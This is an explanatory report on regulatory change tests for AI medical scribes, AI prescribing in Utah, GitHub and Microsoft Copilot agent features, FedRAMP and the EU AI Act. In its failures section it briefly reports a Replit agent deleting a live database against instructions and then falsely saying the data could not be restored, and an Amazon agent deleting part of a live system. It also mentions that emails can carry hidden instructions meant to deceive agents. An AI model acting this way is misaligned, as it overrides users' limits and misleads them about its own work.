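| Suggests a diagnosis or test nobody mentioned | Not if it meets four conditions | Yes | Yes, but some need no registration |
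| Chooses tests and orders them without a doctor | Probably yes | Yes | Yes |

In Britain and Australia, an AI scribe counts as a medical device when it adds clinical ideas that didn't come from the doctor. If the doctor says "let's do a blood count" and the scribe fills in the form for her to approve, it is doing clerical work. It is a medical device if it infers from the conversation that the patient needs a blood count.

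Advertising can also make a scribe a medical device. In one of the MHRA's examples, a scribe that only writes summaries qualifies because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". But if a maker adds an "insights" button that produces possible diagnoses, a disclaimer that the product is not for diagnosis doesn't exempt it from the law.

Summaries are harder to classify than the table suggests, because every summary leaves something out. The TGA accepts software that drafts a letter from a patient's record only if the software doesn't determine what in the record is relevant. A language model probably can't condense 200 pages into one without determining that. A summary that omits a penicillin allergy could also do more harm than a far-fetched diagnosis, because the doctor would probably notice the diagnosis.

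Britain has also changed its position. In 2025 NHS England, which runs England's health service, advised that summarising with generative AI would probably make a scribe a medical device. The MHRA now treats plain summaries as outside medical device law. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* adopts the MHRA's position and tells hospitals to check that a scribe has the right certification for what it can do.

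### What follows from being a medical device

A British maker whose AI scribe suggests diagnoses has to work out its medical device class. The maker declares compliance itself for Class I, but an approved outside body has to certify products in Class IIa or above. A scribe belongs in Class IIa if it supplies "decisive information" for a diagnosis, such as the probability of a disease that the doctor is meant to act on.

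TORTUS, a British AI scribe that writes notes and letters, is a Class I device by its maker's own declaration. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* describes a workshop that the MHRA held in February 2026 with the company, clinicians and other experts. The main difficulty was defining exactly when TORTUS would stop documenting and start supporting decisions, a change that would probably move it to another class.

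Australia has an exemption for software that only makes recommendations to a health professional. The maker must notify the TGA and meet the safety requirements, but doesn't have to enter the product in the national register before selling it. To qualify, the software must not analyse information from another medical device, and it must show how it arrived at each recommendation.

United States law is more permissive. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed administrative software, including billing software, from the legal definition of a device, along with decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). It must work with medical information and give its recommendations to a health professional. The fourth condition, quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways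 from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently and not rely primarily on the recommendation.

That last condition is a problem for a language model, which can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it produced the suggestion. A maker whose product fails one of the conditions would normally have to seek 510(k) clearance.

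The FDA revised its reading of these conditions on 6 January 2026, in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It will now ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The agency's commissioner presented the change as a way to promote innovation in AI, but Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI. The American column in the table is therefore partly inference. They also found it unusual that the FDA made changes of this size without asking for public comment.

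### Who is supposed to notice

The maker of an AI note-taker is the first party responsible for checking whether device law applies to it. In the UK, the MHRA expects makers to check this "with every change of their product". In Australia, a developer that adds a medical function must withdraw the product until it is registered, remove the function, or qualify for an exemption.

The change test is therefore strict on paper, since it applies to every update and depends on what the product now does. But a maker that considers its product an office tool has no duty under British device law to monitor the product's safety after sale, so the regulator receives no routine reports that might show the product has changed.

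Doctors and hospitals are the second check on software updates. The TGA tells health professionals to consider whether an update has introduced functions that change the product's purpose. A GP who finds a new "insights" button would have to recognise that the feature may be a medical device and look it up in the register before using it with patients.

NHS England also keeps a list of suppliers, but Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS* describes it as self-certified. To join, suppliers complete a standard assessment, for which they need a clinical safety case even if the product is not a medical device. This is an advantage over device law alone, as long as the supplier rewrites the safety case when it adds a function.

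The safety of an AI scribe also depends on the doctor reading each note. People at the MHRA workshop described a "reliance bias paradox", in which doctors stop checking because the notes are usually right. Suppose one note in 1,000 contains a dangerous error. A doctor who sees 25 patients a day would get one about every 40 working days. By the second or third dangerous error, she may well be signing notes without reading them, even though the software and its legal status haven't changed.

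### Scribes already past the line

The TGA has searched more actively than other regulators for scribes that do more than take notes. In July 2025 it said users had complained that scribes often proposed diagnoses or treatments beyond their stated purpose, according to The Medical Republic's *AI scribes come under TGA scrutiny*. It then identified about 100 suppliers, received answers from 40 of them to a voluntary survey, and examined the 12 most widely used products.

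Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026) reported the results in October. Eight of the 12 products had functions that probably made them medical devices. Two probably did not, and the TGA needed more information about the other two. The products came from companies including Microsoft, Heidi and Lyrebird, but the article doesn't give the result for each one.

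The TGA noted that many of these scribes had started out as transcription and administrative tools, and that some suppliers "may not have previously considered" device law. If so, those suppliers' products are close to a clear example of creep. Other suppliers may have understood the rules and hoped that nobody would check. We can't tell from the review which suppliers belong to which group.

By August 2026 the TGA was moving from education to enforcement. Tracey Duffy, who heads its product quality division, told a conference that the review had found "scope creep", poor monitoring, and software that influenced doctors' decisions. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) quotes her as saying that some action could follow within 12 months. The agency doesn't plan new legislation, but slides by a TGA official describe a planned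 systematic review of decision-support software whose makers have claimed the exemption (Harradine, 2026, in *Software and AI compliance and reforms*).

The British evidence is thinner. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* found 118 scribes on offer to UK clinicians in November 2025, of which only nine explicitly claimed to be Class I devices. The other 109 were not necessarily breaking the law, since a scribe that only transcribes and summarises now needs no such status. The researchers used public sources such as websites and registers, which may not show everything a product does. England's health safety investigators, HSSIB, have since opened an inquiry into scribes, according to Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026).

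### What trials show about time and accuracy

The benefits of scribes look real but fairly modest. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles to Microsoft's scribe, a competitor called Nabla, or no scribe for two months. Doctors with Nabla cut their time on each note by 9.5 per cent compared with those who had no scribe, or about half a minute on a five-minute note. The difference for Microsoft's scribe was 1.7 per cent, which could easily be chance. The doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so regular users may save more.

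Doctors in the trial reported occasional clinically significant inaccuracies in the notes. Their reports probably understate the errors, because a doctor who doesn't check a note won't find its mistakes. A stricter test would have independent experts compare each note with the recording.

None of this shows whether a scribe gives good medical advice, and testing the model alone wouldn't either. In a chatbot study that Harradine cites, language models identified the right condition in 95 per cent of cases on their own, but members of the public who used them did so in less than 35 per cent. Doctors would surely do better than the public, but a maker that adds suggestions still has to test them with doctors.

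### Utah's planned stages for an AI that prescribes

Utah was more deliberate in authorising software that does far more than take notes. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne. The pilot lasts a year and covers only treatments applied to the skin, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*. Adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles, and the AI produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes.

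ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the stages:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two doctors approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10 per cent sample, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | Not stated |

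To move to the next stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state and has to meet safety targets, including 95 per cent agreement between the AI and the doctors and no serious adverse events. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can't make such an agreement alone, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, because the agency that regulates the profession has to take part. The state therefore has to decide whether the pilot can go ahead at the start and again before each new stage.

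The evidence required is weaker than it sounds. If the doctors agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 89 to 98 per cent. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate of such events could still be 3 per cent, and even with 500 patients it could still be 0.6 per cent. Acne creams seldom cause serious harm, so a rather poor prescriber could meet the safety target. The agreement rate therefore matters most, but it is unclear whether the doctors write down their own choice before they see the AI's. If they don't, they may approve a prescription they would never have written.

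The third stage would catch few rare errors. If the AI issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and five were wrong but caused no reported side effect, a 10 per cent sample would miss all five in about 59 per cent of months. Accounts differ on how often the sampling happens. ABC News describes a monthly sample, but *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a weekly one.

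Critics object to the gradual reduction in human review as well as the numbers. Since January 2026 Utah has let an AI from another company, Doctronic, renew existing prescriptions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10 per cent after that, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter about the pilot. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending it. The Utah Department of Commerce replied to the letter in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In May the campaign group Public Citizen complained that such pilots make human review "episodic rather than continuous" (*Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy*, 2026).

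That is true, and it is the purpose of the plan. Human review of an AI scribe's notes can decline in much the same way when busy doctors stop reading them, but nobody sets a target for when that is safe.

It is also unclear how federal law applies. Utah can relax its own rules on who may prescribe, but not the FDA's rules on devices. Software that analyses scans of a patient's face and prescribes without a doctor seems to fail at least two of the four conditions for decision support, and ABC News' account of the pilot doesn't mention the FDA. The account also doesn't explain what happens if Nolla retrains its AI in the third stage, since the 95 per cent agreement would then apply to a version no longer in use.

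## Copilot: from completing text to acting for the user

In Britain, an AI note-taker becomes a medical device when it starts to suggest diagnoses. Most office software has no comparable legal threshold, so an assistant that used to finish sentences can begin sending emails under the same contract and certificates. Two Microsoft products have gone through this change: GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code, and Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works with programs such as Word, Excel and Outlook. Most of the steps can be dated from GitHub's and Microsoft's own announcements.

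### How GitHub Copilot gained functions

GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together, released Copilot to the public in June 2022. At the time, Copilot suggested the next line or two of code in grey text, and the programmer pressed a key to accept the suggestion.

| Date | New function | Who switched it on | What the user approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Suggests lines of code | The subscriber, or an administrator at a business | Each suggestion |
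| December 2023 | Answers questions in a chat | The subscriber, or an administrator at a business | Any code taken from the chat |
| February 2025 | Edits several files at once | The user | The proposed edits |
| April 2025 | Agent mode: edits files, runs commands and fixes errors | The user, in the settings | Each command, unless the user changed this |
| May 2025 | Coding agent: works on a task in the background (preview) | On by default for individual Pro+ subscribers, off for businesses | The finished changes |
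| March 2026 | Autopilot: agent mode without approvals (preview) | The user, for each session | Nothing until the task is finished |

When GitHub released multi-file editing in February 2025, it also previewed agent mode and showed an early version of the autonomous agent that followed in May. In April, agent mode became available to all users of the code editor VS Code, along with a standard way to connect the model to other programs. GitHub (2025) advertised this connection as access to "any context or capabilities you want". ITdaily's *GitHub Copilot agent mode now generally available in Visual Studio Code* reports that users had to turn agent mode on themselves.

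The coding agent works in its own environment in the cloud and submits a draft pull request, a set of proposed changes that a person can review before merging them. According to GitHub's instructions for the preview, business customers could use the agent only after an administrator had enabled it. In June 2025, GitHub made the agent available by default in all repositories (the stores that hold each project's code) for users who already had access. An administrator who had agreed to a trial might have had only one project in mind. Organisations could still limit the agent to selected repositories, and since March 2026 they can also do so automatically, according to GitHub's *Manage Copilot coding agent repository access via the API* (2026).

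GitHub has added approval steps as well as removed them. In September 2025, it announced that agent mode would ask for confirmation before editing certain sensitive files. The following spring, GitHub (2026) introduced three permission levels called Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot. In Autopilot, agents "approve their own actions" and keep trying until the task is complete. This mode runs without supervision, unlike Tesla's Autopilot, whose name US regulators had criticised because drivers must supervise the system.

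VS Code also moved to weekly releases around then, so an administrator who reviews the product every three months now has about 13 versions to read up on. By August 2026, programmers could start an agent from a conversation in Slack or Microsoft Teams, and GitHub presented this as a way for a whole team to follow and guide the agent's work.

### How Microsoft 365 Copilot gained functions

Microsoft 365 Copilot went on sale to large companies in November 2023. It could already read the mail and files an employee had permission to open, but the employee decided what to do with its drafts and answers.

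| Date | New function | Who switched it on | What the user approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Drafts, summarises and answers questions | An administrator, by assigning licences | Whatever the user sent or saved |
| January 2026 | Copilot Chat in Outlook draws on the whole inbox and calendar | Microsoft, in a general rollout | Whatever the user sent or saved |
| March 2026 | Agent Mode edits documents in Word and Excel | Microsoft, in a general rollout | The user could check the document |
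| 30 March 2026 | Cowork carries out tasks across programs (preview) | On by default for most organisations in the preview programme | Sending messages, changing meetings, editing or moving files |
| 16 June 2026 | Cowork, general release | Off until an administrator enabled it | Sensitive actions |
| By September 2026 | Cowork starts a task when an email or message arrives | The user, once Cowork is on | Sensitive actions |

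Cowork was the largest change. Microsoft's notice to administrators, *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier* (2026), includes the company's answers to a list of compliance questions. To the question of whether the change introduces or significantly modifies agent capabilities that work with customer data, Microsoft answered that Cowork is a new agent that does multi-step work with existing customer data. So the company had applied its own change test and recognised a new kind of function, but in the same notice it told administrators that they didn't need to do anything.

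These organisations had joined Frontier, Microsoft's early access programme, so they had agreed to receive unfinished features, though not this one in particular. In the European Union, Cowork was off by default because of where the data would go rather than what the agent could do.

Microsoft reversed the default for the general release. *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (Microsoft, 2026) says that administrators decide when to enable Cowork and who gets it. This gives organisations a decision to make before the tool is used, but the announcement describes it under cost management, next to spending limits and usage alerts. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork generally available today* adds that preview users would lose access after 1 July unless their organisation set up billing. Some administrators therefore first had to decide whether to pay for a tool that colleagues had relied on for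 three months.

The approvals have also become harder to describe. During the preview, users could choose "Approve & Remember", and their approval then lasted for the rest of the conversation. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026) states that users approve each action before it happens, but also describes tasks that start when an email arrives. If an email arrives overnight and Cowork prepares a reply, the reply must either wait for approval or have been approved in advance.

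In November 2026 Microsoft also began to help users choose which tasks to delegate. *What's new in Copilot Cowork at Ignite 2026* (Microsoft, 2026) describes a feature, still in preview, in which Cowork reads an employee's email, meetings and chats and suggests tasks to hand over. The employee can start the work with one click. *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) describes a new start page where Copilot may recommend moving a request from the chat to Cowork. The user has to agree, but someone who came to ask a question can end up delegating a job. Plugins also let Cowork act in other companies' programs.

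### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 certify

Business customers rarely test such products thoroughly themselves. They ask for the supplier's certificates, usually a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate.

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a company's controls, such as who can access customer data and how the company responds to a break-in. Security is the only subject it must cover. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often a year. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An outside body checks that the company identifies its risks, chooses controls and reviews them. It returns every year and recertifies the company every three years.

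Under both schemes, the auditor checks that the company authorised, tested and approved changes as its own procedures require. A supplier can therefore add an agent and keep its certificates if it followed those procedures and, where necessary, added the new service to the scope of the audit. Neither scheme specifies when a new function requires someone to reassess whether the product is fit for its job.

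Suppose an agent misreads a rent table and emails the wrong amount to 300 tenants. The security controls all worked, since the agent used only files it was allowed to open, sent the messages to the right people and leaked nothing.

Two options come closer to covering such an error. A company can ask its SOC 2 auditor to include "processing integrity", which concerns whether a system's processing is complete and accurate. It can also get certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a newer standard for managing AI, as Microsoft did for Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. That standard covers how an organisation manages its AI, including how it assesses risks, but doesn't set a maximum error rate for the emails.

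### How FedRAMP treats a change

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for checking the security of cloud services, has a much more explicit test for changes, which it loosened in 2026.

FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* describes the older process, in which a provider needed approval from the agency using its service before making most significant changes. An outside assessor planned the tests, the agency approved the plan, the provider made the change, and the agency then judged the results. *Delivering Significant Change* (February 2026) announced that providers could notify agencies instead. *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets out the new rules, which providers could adopt from July 2026 and must follow starting in 2027.

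| Category | Example | Older process | New process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Normal fixes and security patches | No approval | No notice |
| Adaptive | Adding models to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services | Approval first | Notice within 10 business days after the change |
| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that affects federal data in a different way | Approval first | Notice 30 and 10 business days before, and again afterwards |
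| Certification class change | Moving the whole service to another security level | Approval first | New assessment |

FedRAMP had good reason to make the change, because waiting for approval encouraged companies to build separate government versions of their products, which received improvements late, including security improvements. Providers must still analyse the impact of each significant change, record why they categorised it as they did and name the person who approved it. FedRAMP can also require a provider under a corrective action plan to get approval in advance.

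But the provider chooses the category. In draft guidance from May 2025, FedRAMP called the provider "solely responsible" for this choice and expected the vast majority of significant changes to be adaptive. That draft had no AI examples; the two in the table came later, and both depend on what happens to data. Switching an existing agent to a better or worse model would probably count as adaptive, because the data go nowhere new, even though the agent might behave differently in every task. In one week in November 2026, Microsoft added several new models to the commercial version of Cowork.

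An agent like Cowork is harder to classify. It can delete emails that the chat could only read, so it arguably affects data in a different way and counts as transformative. However, FedRAMP's examples of transformative changes are a new outside supplier and training on federal data. A provider could argue that its agent uses the same servers and permissions as the chat and is therefore a large but ordinary improvement. An agency gets six weeks' warning of a transformative change, but it may learn of an ordinary improvement two weeks after it arrives. The new rules also have no equivalent of the European railway criterion that makes companies add up earlier changes.

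Outsiders can't easily see how companies class such changes, because the notices go to the agencies and into the provider's certification records. The public announcements mostly describe where the models run. GitHub (2018) obtained its first FedRAMP authorisation three years before anyone used Copilot. In April 2026, GitHub's *Copilot data residency in US + EU and FedRAMP compliance now available* (2026) announced that all servers running Copilot's models for government customers met FedRAMP's Moderate standard. The announcement doesn't distinguish between single-line code suggestions and the cloud agent, which works autonomously.

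Microsoft brought its assistant to US government customers in stages. It released Copilot in a stricter government cloud in December 2025 and added research and analysis agents there in April 2026. Nextgov's *Microsoft expands Copilot agentic tools in government clouds* (2026) describes compliance in terms of where data are kept, how isolated the system is and which staff can access it. Cowork arrived in the standard government cloud in November. It uses agencies' existing identity checks and permissions, so Microsoft (2026) told them there was "no new trust model to adopt". That is fair for access to data, but agencies now have to trust the assistant to send drafts as well as write them.

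### A risk assessment two years later

Suppose a housing association with 200 officers buys an AI assistant in October 2024 to help them write to tenants. Its data protection officer writes a four-page risk assessment, attaches the supplier's certificates and approves the product as a writing aid. By October 2026 the association still has the same licence, but the IT manager has switched on the agent and set up billing because staff asked for it. The assistant can now send messages and update tenants' records.

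| What the assessment assumed in 2024 | Does it still hold in 2026? |
|---|---|
| The worst result is a badly written draft | No. A tenant may receive a wrong rent demand, or the software may change the wrong record |
| An officer reads every word before it goes out | Only if the officer reads each message before approving it |
| The software uses the text that the officer gives it | No. It searches mail and shared files |
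| A message from outside can't set anything in motion | No. An incoming email can start a task, and may contain instructions meant to deceive the software |
| An officer can undo a mistake by deleting the draft | No. Nobody can reliably take back an email |
| One supplier handles the data | Perhaps not. Other companies may provide the models and plugins |
| A change under an officer's name is that officer's work | No. The agent acts with the officer's permissions |
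| The supplier encrypts the data and controls its own staff's access | Probably yes |

The certificates support only the last assumption. At its annual review, the association confirms that the supplier has renewed them and extends the approval for another year.

The effect of the other changes depends on how staff use the approval button. Suppose 200 officers each let the agent take ten actions a day, one action in 500 is wrong, and officers catch 80 per cent of the errors when they check. The agent then makes four errors a day, of which officers miss 0.8 on average, or 200 in a year of 250 working days. If officers start using a remembered approval for half the actions, two errors a day go unchecked and officers miss another 0.4, so 600 errors a year get through even though the software is the same.

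The association might still be better off, since officers also make mistakes when they work alone. But to know, it would need to measure both error rates, which it had no reason to do when the tool was only a writing aid.

### Failures in 2025 and 2026

The best-known failure happened in July 2025 on Replit, a rival platform for writing software with AI. The investor Jason Lemkin was trying out its agent, which deleted his live database of records on more than 1,200 executives after he had told it not to make any more changes. The agent wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it by rolling back to an earlier version. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company separated test databases from live ones and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

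In December 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro contributed to a 13-hour interruption of a service that shows customers their cloud spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had deleted and rebuilt part of the system. Amazon blamed user error, because the engineer had broader permissions than intended, and said any other tool could have caused the same problem. It then required a second person to review access to live systems. Amazon's explanation is reasonable, but it also shows how much depends on an agent's permissions, since an engineer with the same access would probably have hesitated before deleting a working system.

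Documented failures of Microsoft 365 Copilot have involved audit logs and confidentiality labels. In August 2025 Microsoft fixed a fault that could let Copilot summarise a file without properly recording this in the customer's audit log. The security specialist who had reported the fault criticised Microsoft for not telling customers that their logs might be incomplete. From January 2026, Copilot Chat summarised some emails in users' drafts and sent folders despite confidentiality labels meant to prevent this. Microsoft attributed the problem to a coding error and began rolling out a fix in February. It said nobody had gained access to information they weren't already allowed to see.

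Both faults seem to have come from ordinary software around the model, which failed to keep a record or apply a label, rather than from the model itself. This matters for agents because the vendors' safety argument relies on that software.

Researchers also found security flaws in both Copilots in 2025. The flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot could have exposed company data, and the one in GitHub Copilot could have let an attacker run commands on a programmer's computer. Microsoft patched both and said it knew of no customers affected by the first. In its instructions for personal accounts, Microsoft still warns that Copilot may make mistakes or "be deceived by malicious hidden instructions".

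A handful of incidents can't show how often agents go wrong. Microsoft reports that nearly 80 per cent of the 500 largest US companies use Cowork, but not how many wrong messages Cowork has sent. Carmakers must report certain crashes to NHTSA, while a company whose agent emails the wrong figure usually has to tell a regulator only if the error also counts as a data breach. GitHub counts the incidents that slow or interrupt its services, with eight in October 2026, and a similar count of agents' errors would be useful.

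### The vendors' case

The vendors have a good case that they introduced these functions carefully. Microsoft tested Cowork with volunteers for 11 weeks before the general release, and then left it off until customers turned it on. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 features announced at the company's November 2026 conference, of which 76 were generally available. Several of the most prominent still required the preview programme, an extra licence or both. A vendor can also withdraw a faulty function from its servers within hours.

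GitHub's coding agent has the strongest protection, because it works on a separate copy of the code and a person decides whether to merge the result. The programmer can see every changed line, run the tests and go back to the previous version if something breaks. The weakness is that the reviewer may approve a long list of changes after reading only the first few.

Cowork nominally has comparable controls. It pauses before sensitive actions, follows the employee's existing permissions and leaves entries in the audit log. But companies set those permissions with people in mind. An employee may be allowed to delete 40,000 shared files because nobody expected her to do so. The log helps to reconstruct a mistake, such as a wrongly sent email, but can't prevent it. When Cowork became generally available in June 2026, Microsoft still listed data loss prevention, which stops sensitive information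 from leaving a company, as coming soon.

Microsoft also hasn't published what Cowork had to achieve to leave preview. It reported high satisfaction and fast growth, and said it had used customers' feedback to improve quality. Utah's pilot for AI prescriptions, by contrast, has a stated agreement rate and needs the state's permission for each stage. Microsoft decided when Cowork's preview had gone well enough, and each customer's administrator then decided, without seeing an error rate, whether to turn it on.

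## The EU AI Act and US state laws: when a modified system must be assessed again

The administrators who switched on Microsoft's Cowork had no legal rule for deciding when an assistant has changed enough to need a new assessment. Legislators have begun to write such rules. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains a detailed test for such changes, though the duties that depend on it do not apply yet. California and New York have passed narrower laws for companies that train the most powerful models.

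### What the AI Act counts as a substantial modification

The Act's main safety duties concern high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. A system can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The maker, which the Act calls the provider, must manage the risks, check the training data, allow for human oversight and show that the system is accurate. A conformity assessment before sale confirms that these requirements are met. For most Annex III systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

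As Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains, a substantial modification is a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that has at least one of two effects:

- It affects whether the system meets the high-risk requirements.
- It alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

The modified system then counts as new and needs a new conformity assessment, but the provider does not have to repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect.

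In one of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a program that the vendor assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department starts using the program to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds a function that analyses video recordings of candidates. This is probably a substantial modification, and it makes the retailer the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

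Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the program for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the shortlist cut-off in the settings. The vendor might swap the underlying model for a newer one. In June 2026, the European Commission was still preparing guidance on such cases.

### Changes planned in advance

A change that the provider described and assessed at the start is not a substantial modification, much as with the FDA's predetermined change control plans. This is explicit in the Act for systems that continue to learn after sale. Providers therefore have a reason to define the initial assessment broadly. A vendor that assesses its program only for "entry-level shop jobs" will have to decide whether a later extension to other retail jobs requires a new assessment. A vendor that assesses it for every job in retail avoids that question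 but has more to test before the first sale.

A planned change to one system can still cause problems in another. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first provider recalibrates its program on newer patients, as planned, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. Suppose a patient who used to score 70 now scores 55. The alarm program, which its maker tested with the old scores, now waits longer before it alerts a nurse. Neither provider has made a substantial modification, and nobody has changed the alarm program.

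### The cut-off for systems already on sale

Article 111 of the Act spares high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design changes significantly from that date on. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the cut-off. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), ties it to the day on which the high-risk rules start to apply:

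| System | Old cut-off | New cut-off | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 | 24 months |

The duties for regulated products were originally due to start in August 2027. They were delayed by one year, while the cut-off for existing systems moved by two, from August 2026 to August 2028. Under the old wording, an AI medical device first sold in early 2027 would have had to comply that August. Now it is exempt from the Act's high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly after August 2028, and earlier changes don't count, however large.

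The Omnibus also explains what "already on the market" means. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the cut-off, it can keep selling units of the same design afterwards without extra certification. This rule is clear enough for a scanner, but much less clear for an online program, which has no separate units and may change every week.

Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Article 111 sets no final date for the rest.

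The article also does not define a significant change. Recital 177, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, treats the term as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But the definition of a substantial modification refers to an initial conformity assessment, and a product from before the cut-off may never have had one under the Act. The recital also mentions changes of purpose, but the article mentions only design.

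### Medical devices, machinery, cars and trains

The Act reaches the products in the earlier cases to very different degrees.

| Product | Do the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly? | Main rules for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Yes, if the device needs an outside assessment | The AI Act and medical device law |
| Machinery | No, since July 2026 | Machinery law, with AI requirements due by August 2028 |
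| Cars | No | Type-approval law |
| Trains | No | Railway law, including its additionality criterion |

For medical devices, the outside body checks the AI requirements as part of the usual medical device procedure. The Commission can drop individual AI requirements where medical device law already gives at least equal protection.

For cars and trains, the Act mostly obliges the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new sector rules. Under the Omnibus, those rules are expected to contain matching requirements "in due course", but there is no deadline. The Dutch vehicle authority will therefore keep judging Tesla's updates under type-approval law.

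Machinery was in the same group as medical devices until the Omnibus moved it. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires an outside assessment for certain safety components that continue to learn in use. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, note that this category excludes networks that are trained once and then frozen. A frozen network that detects people near a machine may still need an outside assessment if no harmonised standard exists for it, so whether it counts as high-risk can depend on how quickly a standard is written.

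The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude functions that only offer convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger someone. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of AI that makes a gas appliance burn more efficiently, which is a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. AI that only adjusts the heating schedule is not a safety component, because a fault would at worst leave the house cold. The guidelines also confirm that AI delivered as a software update can be high-risk.

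### Three updates to a recruitment program

Suppose that since 2020 a company has sold private employers in the EU a program that stores job applications and sorts them by date. The company releases three updates to the program.

| Date | Update | Do the high-risk rules apply? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | A learned component ranks the applicants | No, because it arrives before the cut-off |
| March 2028 | A stronger model does the ranking | Doubtful |
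| October 2028 | The program rejects or invites applicants by itself | Very probably |

The first update turns the program into a high-risk system, because Annex III includes software that evaluates job applicants. The update is released a few weeks before the rules take effect, so they do not apply to it. If the company released the same update in January 2028, the rules would apply at once. Seven years of earlier sales would probably not exempt the program, since the exemption in Article 111 covers only high-risk AI systems, and the earlier version, which sorted by date, was not one.

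The second update is the hardest to judge. The company can argue that the program has the same purpose and design, just with a better model. But the new model may rank older applicants or women differently, and the high-risk requirements cover this kind of bias. Schnurr lists changes to the core model among those that may alter a system's risks, but treats a model swap as an open question. A careful company would run both models on the same applications and compare how they rank each group, but the Act doesn't require this unless the high-risk rules already apply.

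After the third update, the program can reject an application without a recruiter looking at it. This affects human oversight, one of the high-risk requirements, so it would not be enough for the company to argue that the program's purpose is still to select applicants. From then on, the whole program must comply with those requirements, including the ranking component that customers have used for 11 months.

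### Office assistants with a new power to act

The recruitment program is high-risk because of what it is for. An office assistant doesn't become high-risk just because it starts sending letters without approval.

How a company advertises its assistant may matter more. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider is offering a high-risk system if it presents its assistant as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the assistant choosing job candidates. Read strictly, this could cover many general assistants, but the guidelines are a draft and will not be binding. The law firm Freshfields notes that, under the same draft, providers can't avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a system into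 parts, even for agents that work through linked actions.

The rules are less clear when nobody chooses a high-risk use. HR staff may first ask an assistant to summarise CVs and later ask it to compare the candidates. An agent with access to a company's files might compare them as one step of a larger task. The Act makes a company the provider if it changes a system's purpose to a high-risk one, but this rule suits a deliberate decision better than a gradual shift in use. Schnurr adds that general-purpose assistants typically have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no assessed version to compare the new one with.

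### Does the rule reward early release and small changes?

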